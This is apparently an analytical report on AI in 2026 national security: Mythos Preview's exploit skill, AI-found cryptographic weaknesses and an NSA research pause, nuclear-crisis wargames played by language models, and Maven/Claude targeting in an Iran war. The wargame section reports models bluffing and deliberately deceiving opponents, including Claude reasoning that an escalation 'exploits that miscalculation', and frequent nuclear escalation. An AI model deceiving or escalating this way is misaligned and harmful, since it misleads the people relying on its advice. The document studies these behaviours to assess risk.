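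Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates the ability to exploit vulnerabilities from the ability to find them. To measure exploitation, Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. The model was about seven months ahead, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. On trend, a model would have reached this level of skill in about November 2026, but Mythos Preview reached it in April. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend.

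Epoch found that some sceptics who argued that GPT-5.5 was as good as Mythos Preview were comparing it with an early version of Mythos Preview. That version was close to GPT-5.5, but partners received a stronger one. Both models also scored so near the maximum on several popular tests that the tests couldn't separate them. This is a practical problem for any threshold based on a benchmark, because the benchmark may stop showing progress just as that progress becomes dangerous.

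The evidence on finding vulnerabilities is much less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on record was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing paid for a lot of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The security startup AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased.

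The curl project, which maintains a widely used and heavily audited code library, was a useful test of Mythos Preview because it had already used several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. Curl is an unusually hard case, though. Armed forces also have software that nobody has audited for years, and any model might find far more vulnerabilities in software like that.

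Epoch concludes that Mythos Preview was clearly better at exploits, and that its advantage in discovery was mainly that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious. Those improvements in discovery are useful because people have to check every report, but they are much less dramatic than the rise in the number of recorded vulnerabilities.

### The dispute over cryptography research

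Most hacking exploits a mistake in a particular program, which the developer can repair. Much of the internet's encryption has a different weakness, because it depends on calculations that are easy to do but extremely hard to reverse. For example, multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, and the widely used RSA method is secure only because nobody can recover the primes from the product in a reasonable time. If an AI finds a much faster way to recover them, users will have to replace RSA altogether.

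Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published in July 2026, describes how researchers used Mythos Preview to find an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and a new attack on a simplified version of AES, a standard cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-breaking agency, that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics relevant to breaking encryption. This progress stayed secret for months. The companies had not broken encryption, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

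On 2 December the NSA and two other US government offices announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption in current use, but said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that on the same day the NSA told the operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics and is meant to withstand a future quantum computer. In the official statements collected by Tsai (2026) in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, the NSA calls the discoveries, together with quantum computing, "a significant threat", while British officials stress that there is no immediate threat. The two statements are compatible. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complains that the US government has not said which encryption methods are weak.

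In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). They had reported the weaknesses promptly, restricted access to the findings and begun adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. The weaknesses do not affect the US post-quantum standards. The companies did not announce a pause in research, and they cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate work won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

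Yet Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had apparently all stopped such research already at the NSA's request, according to two unnamed sources cited in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story. VandeHei, writing a day earlier, was unsure whether all of them had. The sources also describe proposed rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work and give the NSA the first look at significant findings. It is unclear whether the rules would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

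The main argument for a pause is that a rival could steal the results. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China might do this. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how such sensitive work proceeds and who sees it.

Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, replies that foreign companies will do the research that Americans can't. One of the Reuters sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and noted estimates that Chinese AI is 90 days behind. If those estimates also hold for cryptography, and Chinese researchers kept working, the pause used up about two-thirds of the American lead. Cryptographers also have a professional reason to object, because they trust a method only after many people have tried and failed to break it. In July, Willison (2026) quoted the cryptographer Matthew Green, who argued that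 there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at code-breaking, since the world was already choosing replacements for its old methods.

A pause helps if a rival would otherwise steal these attacks, since there is less to steal, but it does little if the rival would discover them independently, and it leaves defenders knowing less. Two companies separately found weaknesses, which suggests that others could too, though the companies haven't said whether they found the same ones.

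### Danzig's argument for urgency

In a 2025 RAND paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Cybersecurity, and National Security*, former US Secretary of the Navy Richard Danzig argued that AI would soon change both attack and defence in cyberspace, and that those who used it first would gain an advantage. He concluded that national security agencies had to act at once instead of waiting for the technology to mature. His argument assumes only models that are very good at working with code, not AGI.

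He was right about the timing. Within about a year of his paper, Mythos Preview was finding flaws in every major operating system, and OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's highest danger threshold.

The advantage of going first is harder to judge. Project Glasswing gave defenders the first use of the model, and they used it to find thousands of software flaws. But those flaws still had to be repaired, and Anthropic warned that defending the world's software might take years, while AI was likely to advance substantially within months. The head start was also short, because GPT-5.5 was not far behind and the public had Fable 5 by June. Sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5's release did not lead to a cyber catastrophe. That is reassuring, but it covers only one model over a short period and doesn't settle much about more capable ones.

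Danzig's advice also doesn't fully fit government agencies, because companies made the key discoveries. In the cryptography case, the NSA depended on companies to report their findings, then asked them to slow down. Danzig's reasoning can support either side of that dispute. A pause wastes the advantage if it comes from having and using better models, but if it comes from knowing about a weakness, secrecy protects it until someone else finds that weakness.

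### Whether a general score would have given warning

Anthropic attributes Mythos's cyber skill to its strong coding and reasoning, so a general measure of AI progress should have captured some of the change. In *Claude Mythos #3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the model with Epoch's general index of AI capability. He concluded that Mythos did not break the trend, after allowing for the time that had passed and developers' renewed ability to build larger models, but he thought that cyber capabilities had crossed a threshold and become "quite scary". Fox, in *5 Takes on Mythos*, also sees a "dangerous threshold effect" rather than hype.

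If they are right, planners could have seen from a general index that models were improving steadily, but nobody knew which score would correspond to the ability to find flaws in every major browser. People can learn that only by testing the model on software.

The AGI score would have helped even less. None of its ten components measures hacking ability, and a model could excel at hacking and still score zero for long-term memory storage. A planner waiting for a score of 75% would have had no 2026 results to use. Marcus, who doubts that Mythos is AGI, calls the question "a red herring" because AI can cause harm without being AGI.

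Direct tests of hacking gave an earlier and more specific signal. GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise in August 2025, and its successor GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI said in December that it was planning as though each new model could reach its High threshold for cybersecurity. Capture-the-flag exercises are artificial, so a score of 76% doesn't mean that a model can break into a real network. But a 49-point rise in about three months was a good reason to start testing on more realistic targets.

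### How much notice defence bodies had

The public record contains several warnings before the events of April and December.

| Date | Event | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | OpenAI warns that new models could reach High for cyber | Public |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 shows a notable jump in cyber ability | Public |
| April 2026 | Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview | Public; partners had been using it for weeks |
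| Summer 2026 | AI companies and US officials discuss progress on encryption | Companies and US government |
| July 2026 | Anthropic publishes its attacks on HAWK and simplified AES | Public |
| August 2026 | OpenAI cannot rule out Critical ability in Astra | Public |
| December 2026 | NSA tells military networks to speed up their change of encryption | Public |

A defence body without inside information had about four months between OpenAI's warning and the announcement of Mythos Preview. It had only about two months after Opus 4.6, which IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* identifies as a notable jump. Some American officials knew more, because Anthropic was already discussing Mythos with them in April. VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. Countries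 with neither a frontier AI company nor a close relationship with Washington presumably had to rely on the announcements.

By the summer, official warnings were blunt. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* quotes a statement from a body of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand: "The timeline is not years, it is months". Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that in August more than 100 companies also warned that organisations had only months to prepare. Organisations can install updates, disconnect old equipment and rehearse for an attack in a few months, but replacing the software in a fleet of ships takes far longer.

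Governments had spent years preparing to replace vulnerable encryption because they were worried about quantum computers. The United States approved its first post-quantum standards in 2024, and *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) notes that the NSA's rules for national security systems already included a deadline of 1 January 2027. The replacement for the weak methods therefore existed before AI made the change more urgent. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward their own changeover from several years away to the first half of 2027.

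Even so, preparation for a break in encryption has to start well before the break. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later. A rule of thumb from the mathematician Michele Mosca shows how much this matters. Let $x$ be the number of years a message must stay secret, $y$ the number of years needed to change the encryption, and $z$ the number of years until an enemy can break the old method. Some secrets will leak early if

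$$x+y>z$$

Suppose military plans must stay secret for eight years, switching to new encryption takes four, and an enemy will be able to break the old encryption in ten. A message sent under the old encryption just before the switch ends in year four must stay secret until year twelve, but the enemy could read it from year ten. To protect every message, the new encryption would have to be in place by year two, so the four-year switch should have started two years ago.

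## Language models as leaders in simulated nuclear crises

Human-like abilities matter in a nuclear crisis, whereas testers can measure a model's hacking skill on software without asking whether it thinks like a person. A leader has to work out what the other side believes and intends (psychologists call this theory of mind), decide when to mislead it, judge how far to trust their own reading of events, and plan under a deadline. Google DeepMind's list includes these abilities under social cognition, metacognition and executive functions.

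*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested language models in detail as the leaders of two nuclear powers in a wargame, a simulated conflict in which the players make the decisions. Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, also collected about 780,000 words of the reasoning the models wrote before their moves.

### The rules of Payne's game

The players were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, making 21 games and 329 turns. The two invented states loosely resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Alpha has better technology and 1,944 nuclear warheads, while Beta has 347 warheads and a much larger army.

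Each turn has three phases. The model first assesses the situation, the opponent's honesty and its own abilities. It then predicts the opponent's next action. Finally, it publicly signals what it intends to do and chooses an action, which can differ from the signal. Both sides move at once, and neither sees the other's signal until the following turn. Each model gets a record of the opponent's last five signals and actions, and major betrayals stay on the record longer.

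The actions come from a ladder of 30 options, adapted from one that the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn published in 1965. Payne gave each option a value, but the models saw only the descriptions. These are some of the rungs:

| Value | Option | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| −95 | Complete surrender | Unconditional withdrawal, with reparations |
| −5 | Minimal concession | Symbolic gestures of restraint |
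| 0 | Return to start line | Forces go back to their positions before the crisis |
| 80 | Major conventional operations | Full-scale assault without nuclear weapons |
| 125 | Nuclear signalling | Announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration |
| 350 | Nuclear threat | Targeting the opponent's forces and demanding withdrawal |
| 450 | Limited nuclear use | Tactical (battlefield) nuclear strike on a military target |
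| 725 | Expanded nuclear campaign | Several tactical strikes |
| 850 | Strategic nuclear threat | Targeting major cities and demanding surrender |
| 1000 | Strategic nuclear war | Nuclear attack on the capital and population centres |

After each turn, the state on the higher rung gains territory, and a lead of five points wins the game outright. Actions at 125 or above on the ladder have a 5–15% chance of an accident that moves them up one to three rungs. Only the side that has the accident learns that the escalation was unintended.

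Nine games had no deadline apart from a general limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at the deadline won.

### How often the models used nuclear weapons

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Reached 450 or above | 86% | 64% | 79% |
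| Reached 850 or above | 64% | 36% | 29% |
| Reached 1000 | 0% | 14% | 7% |
| Actions that matched the signal | 72% | 75% | 50% |
| Average error in predicting the opponent | 85 points | 97 points | 149 points |

(The wins leave out the three games that models played against themselves.)

At least one side reached 450 or above in 95% of the games, which Payne describes as near-universal nuclear use. The one exception was GPT-5.2's game against itself, which ran for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling.

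The 95% figure counts games rather than individual decisions. A forum post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, points out that no model took actions at that level more than 11% of the time. The band from 450 upwards also includes two threats, at 850 and 950, that involve no detonation. Claude never went above 850, and in its reasoning it described one such threat as "staying below actual nuclear use". Payne reports three cases in which a state made a threat of this kind before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. The share of games with a nuclear attack may therefore be somewhat lower than 95%.

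The forum post's main objection is to the random accidents in Payne's simulation, which could only make an action more aggressive. They occurred on 46 turns and turned two of GPT-5.2's choices, at 725 and 950, into strategic nuclear war. Only Gemini chose that option deliberately, and it did so once. An accident could also turn a nuclear threat into nuclear use, so the totals partly reflect chance.

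In about 650 actions, the models never chose any of the eight concessions, even when they were losing. Payne suggests that training may make surrender hard to learn, or that the models treat every concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler explanation is that, under the game's rules, the side on the lower rung loses territory, so conceding helps the opponent win.

Nuclear threats rarely worked. Payne could observe the opponent's response to 268 actions at 125 or above, and opponents de-escalated after 25% of them. For actions at 450 or above, Payne reports 18% in one place and 14% (4 of 28) in another.

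### The effect of a deadline

GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models and won six of its eight games with deadlines. It reached 450 or above in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Its median highest action per game was 175 in open-ended games and 900 in games with deadlines. Payne concludes that a model that looks safely restrained under one time frame may become dangerous under another, so safety tests should vary the time frame.

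However, the scenarios with deadlines also had different stories from the open-ended ones. The prompt for one deadline scenario includes a warning of an imminent nuclear attack and the statement that "success requires decisive nuclear action". The prompt for another includes the statement that "all options must be considered" when the alternative is national annihilation. The open-ended scenarios put heavy pressure on the leaders' reputations but contain nothing so explicit. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

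A final turn also changes which move is best, because a player who uses nuclear weapons on the last turn avoids the response they would face if they used them on turn 5 of 40. GPT-5.2 reasoned in much the same way in a contest over mineral deposits, writing that "there is no future turn to recover". Real crises have deadlines too, but their consequences continue afterwards, so an adviser that treats a deadline as the end of the game would give terrible advice.

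### One game, turn by turn

In the "Regime Survival" scenario, each leader learns that the other side wants to overthrow its government, and the game ends on turn 20. GPT-5.2 played this scenario against Gemini, and at turn 13 it wrote in its self-assessment that "existential framing and time pressure risk biasing assessments toward worst-case interpretations". Payne gives GPT-5.2's moves for the last three turns.

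| Turn | GPT-5.2's signal | GPT-5.2's choice | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | Nuclear posturing (175) | Nuclear posturing (175) | As chosen |
| 18 | Nuclear threat (350) | Major conventional operations (80) | As chosen |
| 19 | Expanded nuclear campaign (725) | Expanded nuclear campaign (725) | Strategic nuclear war (1000), by accident |

On turn 17, GPT-5.2 moved tactical nuclear weapons forward, as it had announced. On turn 18, it announced a nuclear threat but launched only a conventional assault. Before turn 19, Gemini could see this mismatch in the record, along with earlier cases where GPT-5.2's actions had differed from its statements.

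Gemini cited that pattern in its reasoning on turn 19 and predicted an all-out conventional attack because GPT-5.2 would be "fearing my 95% nuclear superiority". This was reasonable given the record, but it gave too little weight to the time limit.

GPT-5.2 was behind on territory, with one turn left after this one. In its reasoning, it predicted that Gemini would expand its own nuclear attacks, and it chose several tactical strikes "strictly limited to military targets in the disputed theater". An accident then moved the action three rungs up the escalation ladder to an attack on cities, which ended the game.

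Payne interprets GPT-5.2 as having built a reputation for restraint and then exploited it, though he leaves open whether it did so intentionally. The moves only partly support this. GPT-5.2 did bluff on turn 18, but on turn 19 it signalled exactly what it chose. Because both sides moved at once, Gemini could not have seen that signal in time to be fooled or warned by it. The reasons Payne quotes for the strike are about territory, time and Gemini's next move, not Gemini's false sense of security. The strike looks more like a last resort than a trap prepared over 18 turns.

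### Inferring deception and theory of mind from text

Claude's behavior is better evidence of deception. At low levels of escalation, its actions matched its signals 84% of the time. Between 200 and 500 on the escalation ladder, its actions went beyond its signals 70% of the time, and above 500 they did so 60% of the time. Random inconsistency would produce errors in both directions, but above 500 Claude never did less than it had announced. Accidents may account for part of this, since they only push upwards and only happen at nuclear levels. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026), a summary for King's College, quotes Claude's reasoning for one of these jumps. Claude said that the opponent probably expected restraint because of Claude's earlier responses, and that "this dramatic escalation exploits that miscalculation". Claude had identified a false belief, its cause and a way to use it,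 and its action matched that reasoning.

As evidence of theory of mind, Payne uses the models' written assessments of each other and their predictions of each other's moves. Claude's predictions were off by an average of 85 points on a ladder that runs from −95 to 1000. An error that small doesn't necessarily show theory of mind, because an opponent that does much the same thing every turn is easy to predict. It would be useful to compare Claude's predictions with those of a simple rule that expects the opponent to repeat its last move.

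The evidence on self-assessment is weaker still. In its game against itself, Claude wrote that it might be underestimating the risks of further escalation, then went to 850 on the same turn. GPT-5.2 accurately described its failure to turn awareness into better predictions, but its predictions still didn't improve. Payne calls the metacognition credible, but the prompts required every model to rate its own forecasting and self-knowledge on every turn, and a model that can write plausible self-criticism on request doesn't necessarily use it when making decisions.

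The main rival explanation is that the models reproduce patterns in their training data. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) argues that published nuclear strategy is mostly about threats, resolve and deterrence, with much less on how to de-escalate or accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while officials express their doubts in private. A model trained on the public record would therefore learn a version of leaders' thinking that is more aggressive than the real one.

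Some of Payne's evidence fits this explanation well. He presents Gemini as a "madman" that deliberately cultivated an unpredictable image, as Richard Nixon did. But the briefing for Beta's leader already describes him as unpredictable, with a decision style of "intuitive with bravado", and Gemini's reasoning repeats those words. Payne also illustrates Gemini's approach with a quotation about "my unpredictable reputation" that, according to his footnote, comes from Claude playing Beta. It is from turn 1, when the only source of a reputation was the briefing.

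But the briefing can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.2 also played Beta in some games and never used unpredictability as a strategy. Kahn's work was presumably in all three models' training data, yet they played very differently. Human strategists also learn from Kahn, so learning from him doesn't rule out reasoning. The practical question is whether a model can abandon a familiar strategy when the situation calls for a different one.

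*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) reports a cleaner test, in which nine models advised a nuclear-armed state on the last move of a board game against an opponent with no nuclear weapons. Launching always won, but in one version the state was about to win anyway. In that version, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended launching in 40% of runs when prompted in English and in none when prompted in Japanese.

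Touchent then kept the prompt in English and changed only the language Claude had to reason in. Claude launched 93% of the time when reasoning in English and 37% when reasoning in Japanese. The strategic situation was identical, so a pure calculation of advantage should have given the same answer in both languages. Claude's reasoning in Japanese included moral costs that the prompt never mentioned, which suggests that the text a model has learned from affects its decisions as well as its vocabulary. However, five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language.

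League and Dawson (2026) report a simpler case of recitation in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* In their Napoleonic wargames, the model playing France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened in the game.

### Earlier experiments and the missing human players

Two studies from 2024 started this line of research. In one, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues used five language models to run eight invented nations through a 14-day crisis. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), each game began from a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyber attack, and the nations chose from 27 actions ranging from negotiation to war. All five models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, notes that the most escalatory model was the only one without reinforcement learning from human feedback,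 which trains models to give answers that people rate highly.

Payne suspects that the same training explains GPT-5.2's restraint in open-ended games, and the 2024 result is consistent with that. Panda and Reddie describe his hypothesis as nearly the reverse, that this training makes models escalate. Payne's experiment added memory, separate signals and longer contests between two players, so it could measure reputation and deception, which can't be measured by counting aggressive actions.

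The other study, by Max Lamparth and colleagues, gave 107 national security experts a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and compared their teams' decisions with those of teams simulated by language models. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) note in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* that this game had no nuclear options. Payne writes that the models were "significantly more aggressive" than the experts, but the study's own wording, as quoted by Touchent, is that their responses "can be more aggressive". Payne also reports that those older models could not represent meaningful differences between opponents. The 2026 models at least write different assessments of different rivals.

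Payne's tournament had no human players. He compares the models with history, in which no state has used nuclear weapons since 1945. That record doesn't show how people would play his game, where nobody dies and the player who chooses the higher rung on the escalation ladder gains territory. League and Dawson say that wargames give human players a strong bias towards action too. Human experts might well use fewer nuclear weapons than the models did, but Payne's experiment didn't test this.

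Few studies have systematically compared language models with people, according to *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), which compares them in simulations originally designed for human training. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) reports on a wargame at George Mason University in which people faced an AI that played Russia in an Arctic crisis. The AI kept up the pressure, but it tended to behave too rationally and could underplay a leader's psychology and the regime's politics. Staff who rehearsed only against such an AI might be badly prepared for an impulsive opponent.

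### Later tests with different rules

League and Dawson, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, expected their AI players to escalate as Payne's had. In their first set-up, two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute avoided war, though they carried out nuclear demonstrations. In the second, one state received new tactical nuclear weapons, and both still found a way out of the crisis. The players used nuclear weapons only when that state was explicitly told to settle the dispute on its own terms.

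This suggests that the escalation comes from the goals in the game, not from the models. But there were only a few runs of each set-up, and the players could write any move instead of picking from a menu, so League and Dawson can't say which difference from Payne's game mattered. They propose a few hundred runs of one model in one scenario, varying the goals and the menu separately, which would be cheap and could settle much of the argument.

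Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and Scale AI, tested eight models on 151 written scenarios, half of them about escalation. Each model answered every version of each question five times, for about 380,000 answers in total. The models chose nuclear use in under 2% of escalation answers and nuclear threats in 8–22%, depending on the model.

These rates are far lower than Payne's, in large part because they are measured per decision instead of per game. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or 32 decisions between the two players. If every decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 48% of such games would include it. The rest of the gap could come from the rules, since Jensen and colleagues did not reward a model for outbidding an opponent.

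The most worrying result for a military user is that the models often gave different answers to the same question. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24% of them, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs but not in others, which should not happen when the question is unchanged. Models also chose a threat or use of nuclear weapons in 31% of answers when advising North Korea, compared with about 10% when advising the United States, though some of that gap may reflect real differences in doctrine.

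### What this says about advice to commanders

"No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Payne told Axios in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of nuclear use. Payne is concerned about models that advise human strategists. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* likewise warns that language models used to define problems and analyse missions can influence nuclear decisions indirectly. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that governments are unlikely ever to delegate a launch, and that the danger is that AI makes people more likely to miscalculate or hurry.

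Simulations are good for finding out what changes a model's advice. Experiments so far suggest that the deadline, the stated goal, the country and the language of reasoning can all do so. Before relying on a model, a headquarters could ask it for options in the same crisis several times with a 48-hour limit and several times without one. If nuclear options appear only with the limit, the staff should know that before a real crisis, when their prompts will almost certainly mention deadlines.

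The simulations can't show how often a model would recommend nuclear use in a real crisis, because the rates depend heavily on the simulation's rules. They also can't show what a commander would do with the recommendation. An officer might reject an extreme option at once, or might pick a conventional strike that looks moderate by comparison. Testing this would require teams of officers to play the same crisis with and without a model's advice, which none of these experiments did.

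### Whether these abilities could serve as a threshold

Forecasting an opponent is the easiest of these abilities to turn into a capability threshold. Experienced officers could play Payne's game, and their average error would be the human baseline. A model that predicted their moves better than the median officer did would pass. Knowing whether one's own model and a rival's pass would help in judging how easily each side could be outguessed.

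Deception is harder to score. Gemini's actions differed from its signals most often, but it won the fewest games because its opponents stopped believing those signals. A test of deception would have to measure whether the opponent formed a false belief and was worse off as a result, which requires the opponent's predictions as well as the deceiver's moves. A good score for self-assessment would be misleading unless the model also acted on its written assessment.

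None of these scores would show what a model is likely to recommend. GPT-5.2 was tested in three of the experiments. In Payne's open-ended games, it was so restrained that it lost every match against another model. On Jensen and colleagues' questions, it chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time. In Touchent's board game, it launched in at least 93% of runs under every condition, against an opponent that could not retaliate. Its ability to reason about an opponent presumably didn't change across these experiments, so a planner who knew only that the model had passed a theory-of-mind threshold could not have predicted any of the results.

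## AI-assisted targeting in the 2026 war on Iran

American forces used AI to help choose targets in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. Their main system was Palantir's Maven Smart System. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that Maven helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Maven is mostly narrow software with a general-purpose language model attached, so the war provides some evidence about how much human-like ability AI needs to have a large military effect.

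### From sensor data to a strike

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to search drone footage for possible targets. The system has since grown to cover most of the targeting process. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, and Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, describe roughly these steps:

1. Maven gathers satellite and drone images, radar signals, electronic communications and other data, and puts them on one map of the battlefield.
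2. Computer vision marks objects in the images, and intelligence analysts review them.
3. The software can list possible targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them. Staff identify and locate each target, discard any that would be unlawful to attack and set priorities.
4. The software finds the unit best placed to strike each target, and proposes a weapon and a route of attack.
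5. The request goes up the chain of command, where a commander approves or rejects it.

After a strike, the software can use damage reports to produce a new list of targets within minutes. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, says that Maven does the work of eight or nine separate systems.

Anthropic's Claude became Maven's language model in late 2024. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Claude scans and summarises relevant documents. According to the New York Times (2026), Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven to identify points of interest. Klare describes a larger role, in which commanders can use the two together to generate and rank target lists.

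Wood and colleagues note that a system that only processes intelligence can make the same mistakes as one that recommends targets, so the difference between them may matter less than it seems. If a summary describes a site as a naval base and leaves out the school next door, the officer who reads it may make the same decision as one who sees the base on a list of recommended targets.

In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Katrina Manson, who wrote a history of Project Maven, told Hendrix that people used to take part at six points in the decision cycle. She said software was taking over three of these and people were becoming supervisors at a fourth, though they still made the final decision to strike. Manson did her reporting in 2023 and 2024, so the balance may have changed since then.

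### One target every 86 seconds

A thousand targets in 24 hours is an average of one every 86 seconds. Officers may have had longer than that to consider each target, because a military headquarters can work on many at once.

The average number of targets under review at once is their arrival rate multiplied by the average review time. If 1,000 targets arrived steadily each day and each review took four hours, about 167 reviews would be going on at once. That is plausible for an organisation the size of the Pentagon, which in 2024 was already extending Maven to thousands of users at five major commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*).

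Much of the targeting work also happens before a war starts. Albergotti's sources say that a fixed site such as a military base is usually on a list that the United States has compiled over decades and that military lawyers scrutinize. Reviewers then check the site again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. The first day's targets may therefore have received far more attention than later ones. The pace slowed after that day. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, an average of about one every four minutes.

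Staff time per target would be a better measure, but nobody has published the number of reviewers in the Iran campaign. Older evidence shows how far staff time could fall. Probasco, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, studied the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps in 2023 and early 2024. Using Maven, the corps's targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of an Iraq war cell that had more than 2,000 staff and was reputed to be the most efficient in American history. Army leaders hoped that firing units would eventually make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions not to strike.

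The table applies those staff numbers to 1,000 targets. It assumes that everybody works without a break and does nothing else.

| Staff | Time for 1,000 targets | Staff time per target |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 24 hours | 48 hours |
| 20 | 24 hours | 29 minutes |
| 20 | 1 hour | 72 seconds |

The last row is a worst case, because the army did not specify a single cell of 20 in its goal. Even so, the first two rows have the same average interval between strikes, while the time available for checking differs by a factor of 100. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window for review, which may be true but can't be inferred from the 86-second figure.

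### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children, and 95 wounded. Iranian state media put the death toll at 168 children and 14 adults. The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guard base and had once been part of it.

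Of the three explanations in press accounts, outdated intelligence has the most support. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) cites reported findings that the United States was responsible and had relied on old targeting data, and calls this a failure to take all feasible precautions. Klare reports that American intelligence maps did not show that the building had become a school. The change was not hard to discover. The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* notes that the school had a website and had been online for years. Satellite images also showed new walls and a separate entrance.

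The second explanation is that people ignored warnings. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, three sources told CNN that Pentagon staff, for the sake of "expediency", had disregarded repeated alerts to re-verify old intelligence. The alerts appeared in the platform the staff used to develop targets. The Decoder also reports that the military missed a note identifying the site as a school.

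The third explanation, over-reliance on AI, is the most disputed. Klare describes a preliminary military assessment that the site was added to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, but he also calls AI's role unclear. Albergotti's sources blame the people who built the target list over many years, and say the military uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets. Albergotti concludes that the early speculation about AI was wrong. Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error.

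Many of these sources are anonymous, and some may want to protect the programme or their colleagues. Their accounts also conflict less than they seem to. Analysts could have left a wrong entry in a database years ago, and software could then have copied it to a fast-moving strike list without making a new mistake. Whether that counts as an AI failure depends on whether the software should have caught the error.

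*Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. Amnesty International USA quotes him as saying that the strike did not cross the company's red lines because "a human made that final call, not Claude". This addresses who had authority over the strike, but not whether an AI-generated summary or ranking influenced the officer who gave the order. Anthropic may have no way to find out, since outsiders, according to Manson, never see the full use of such tools on classified networks.

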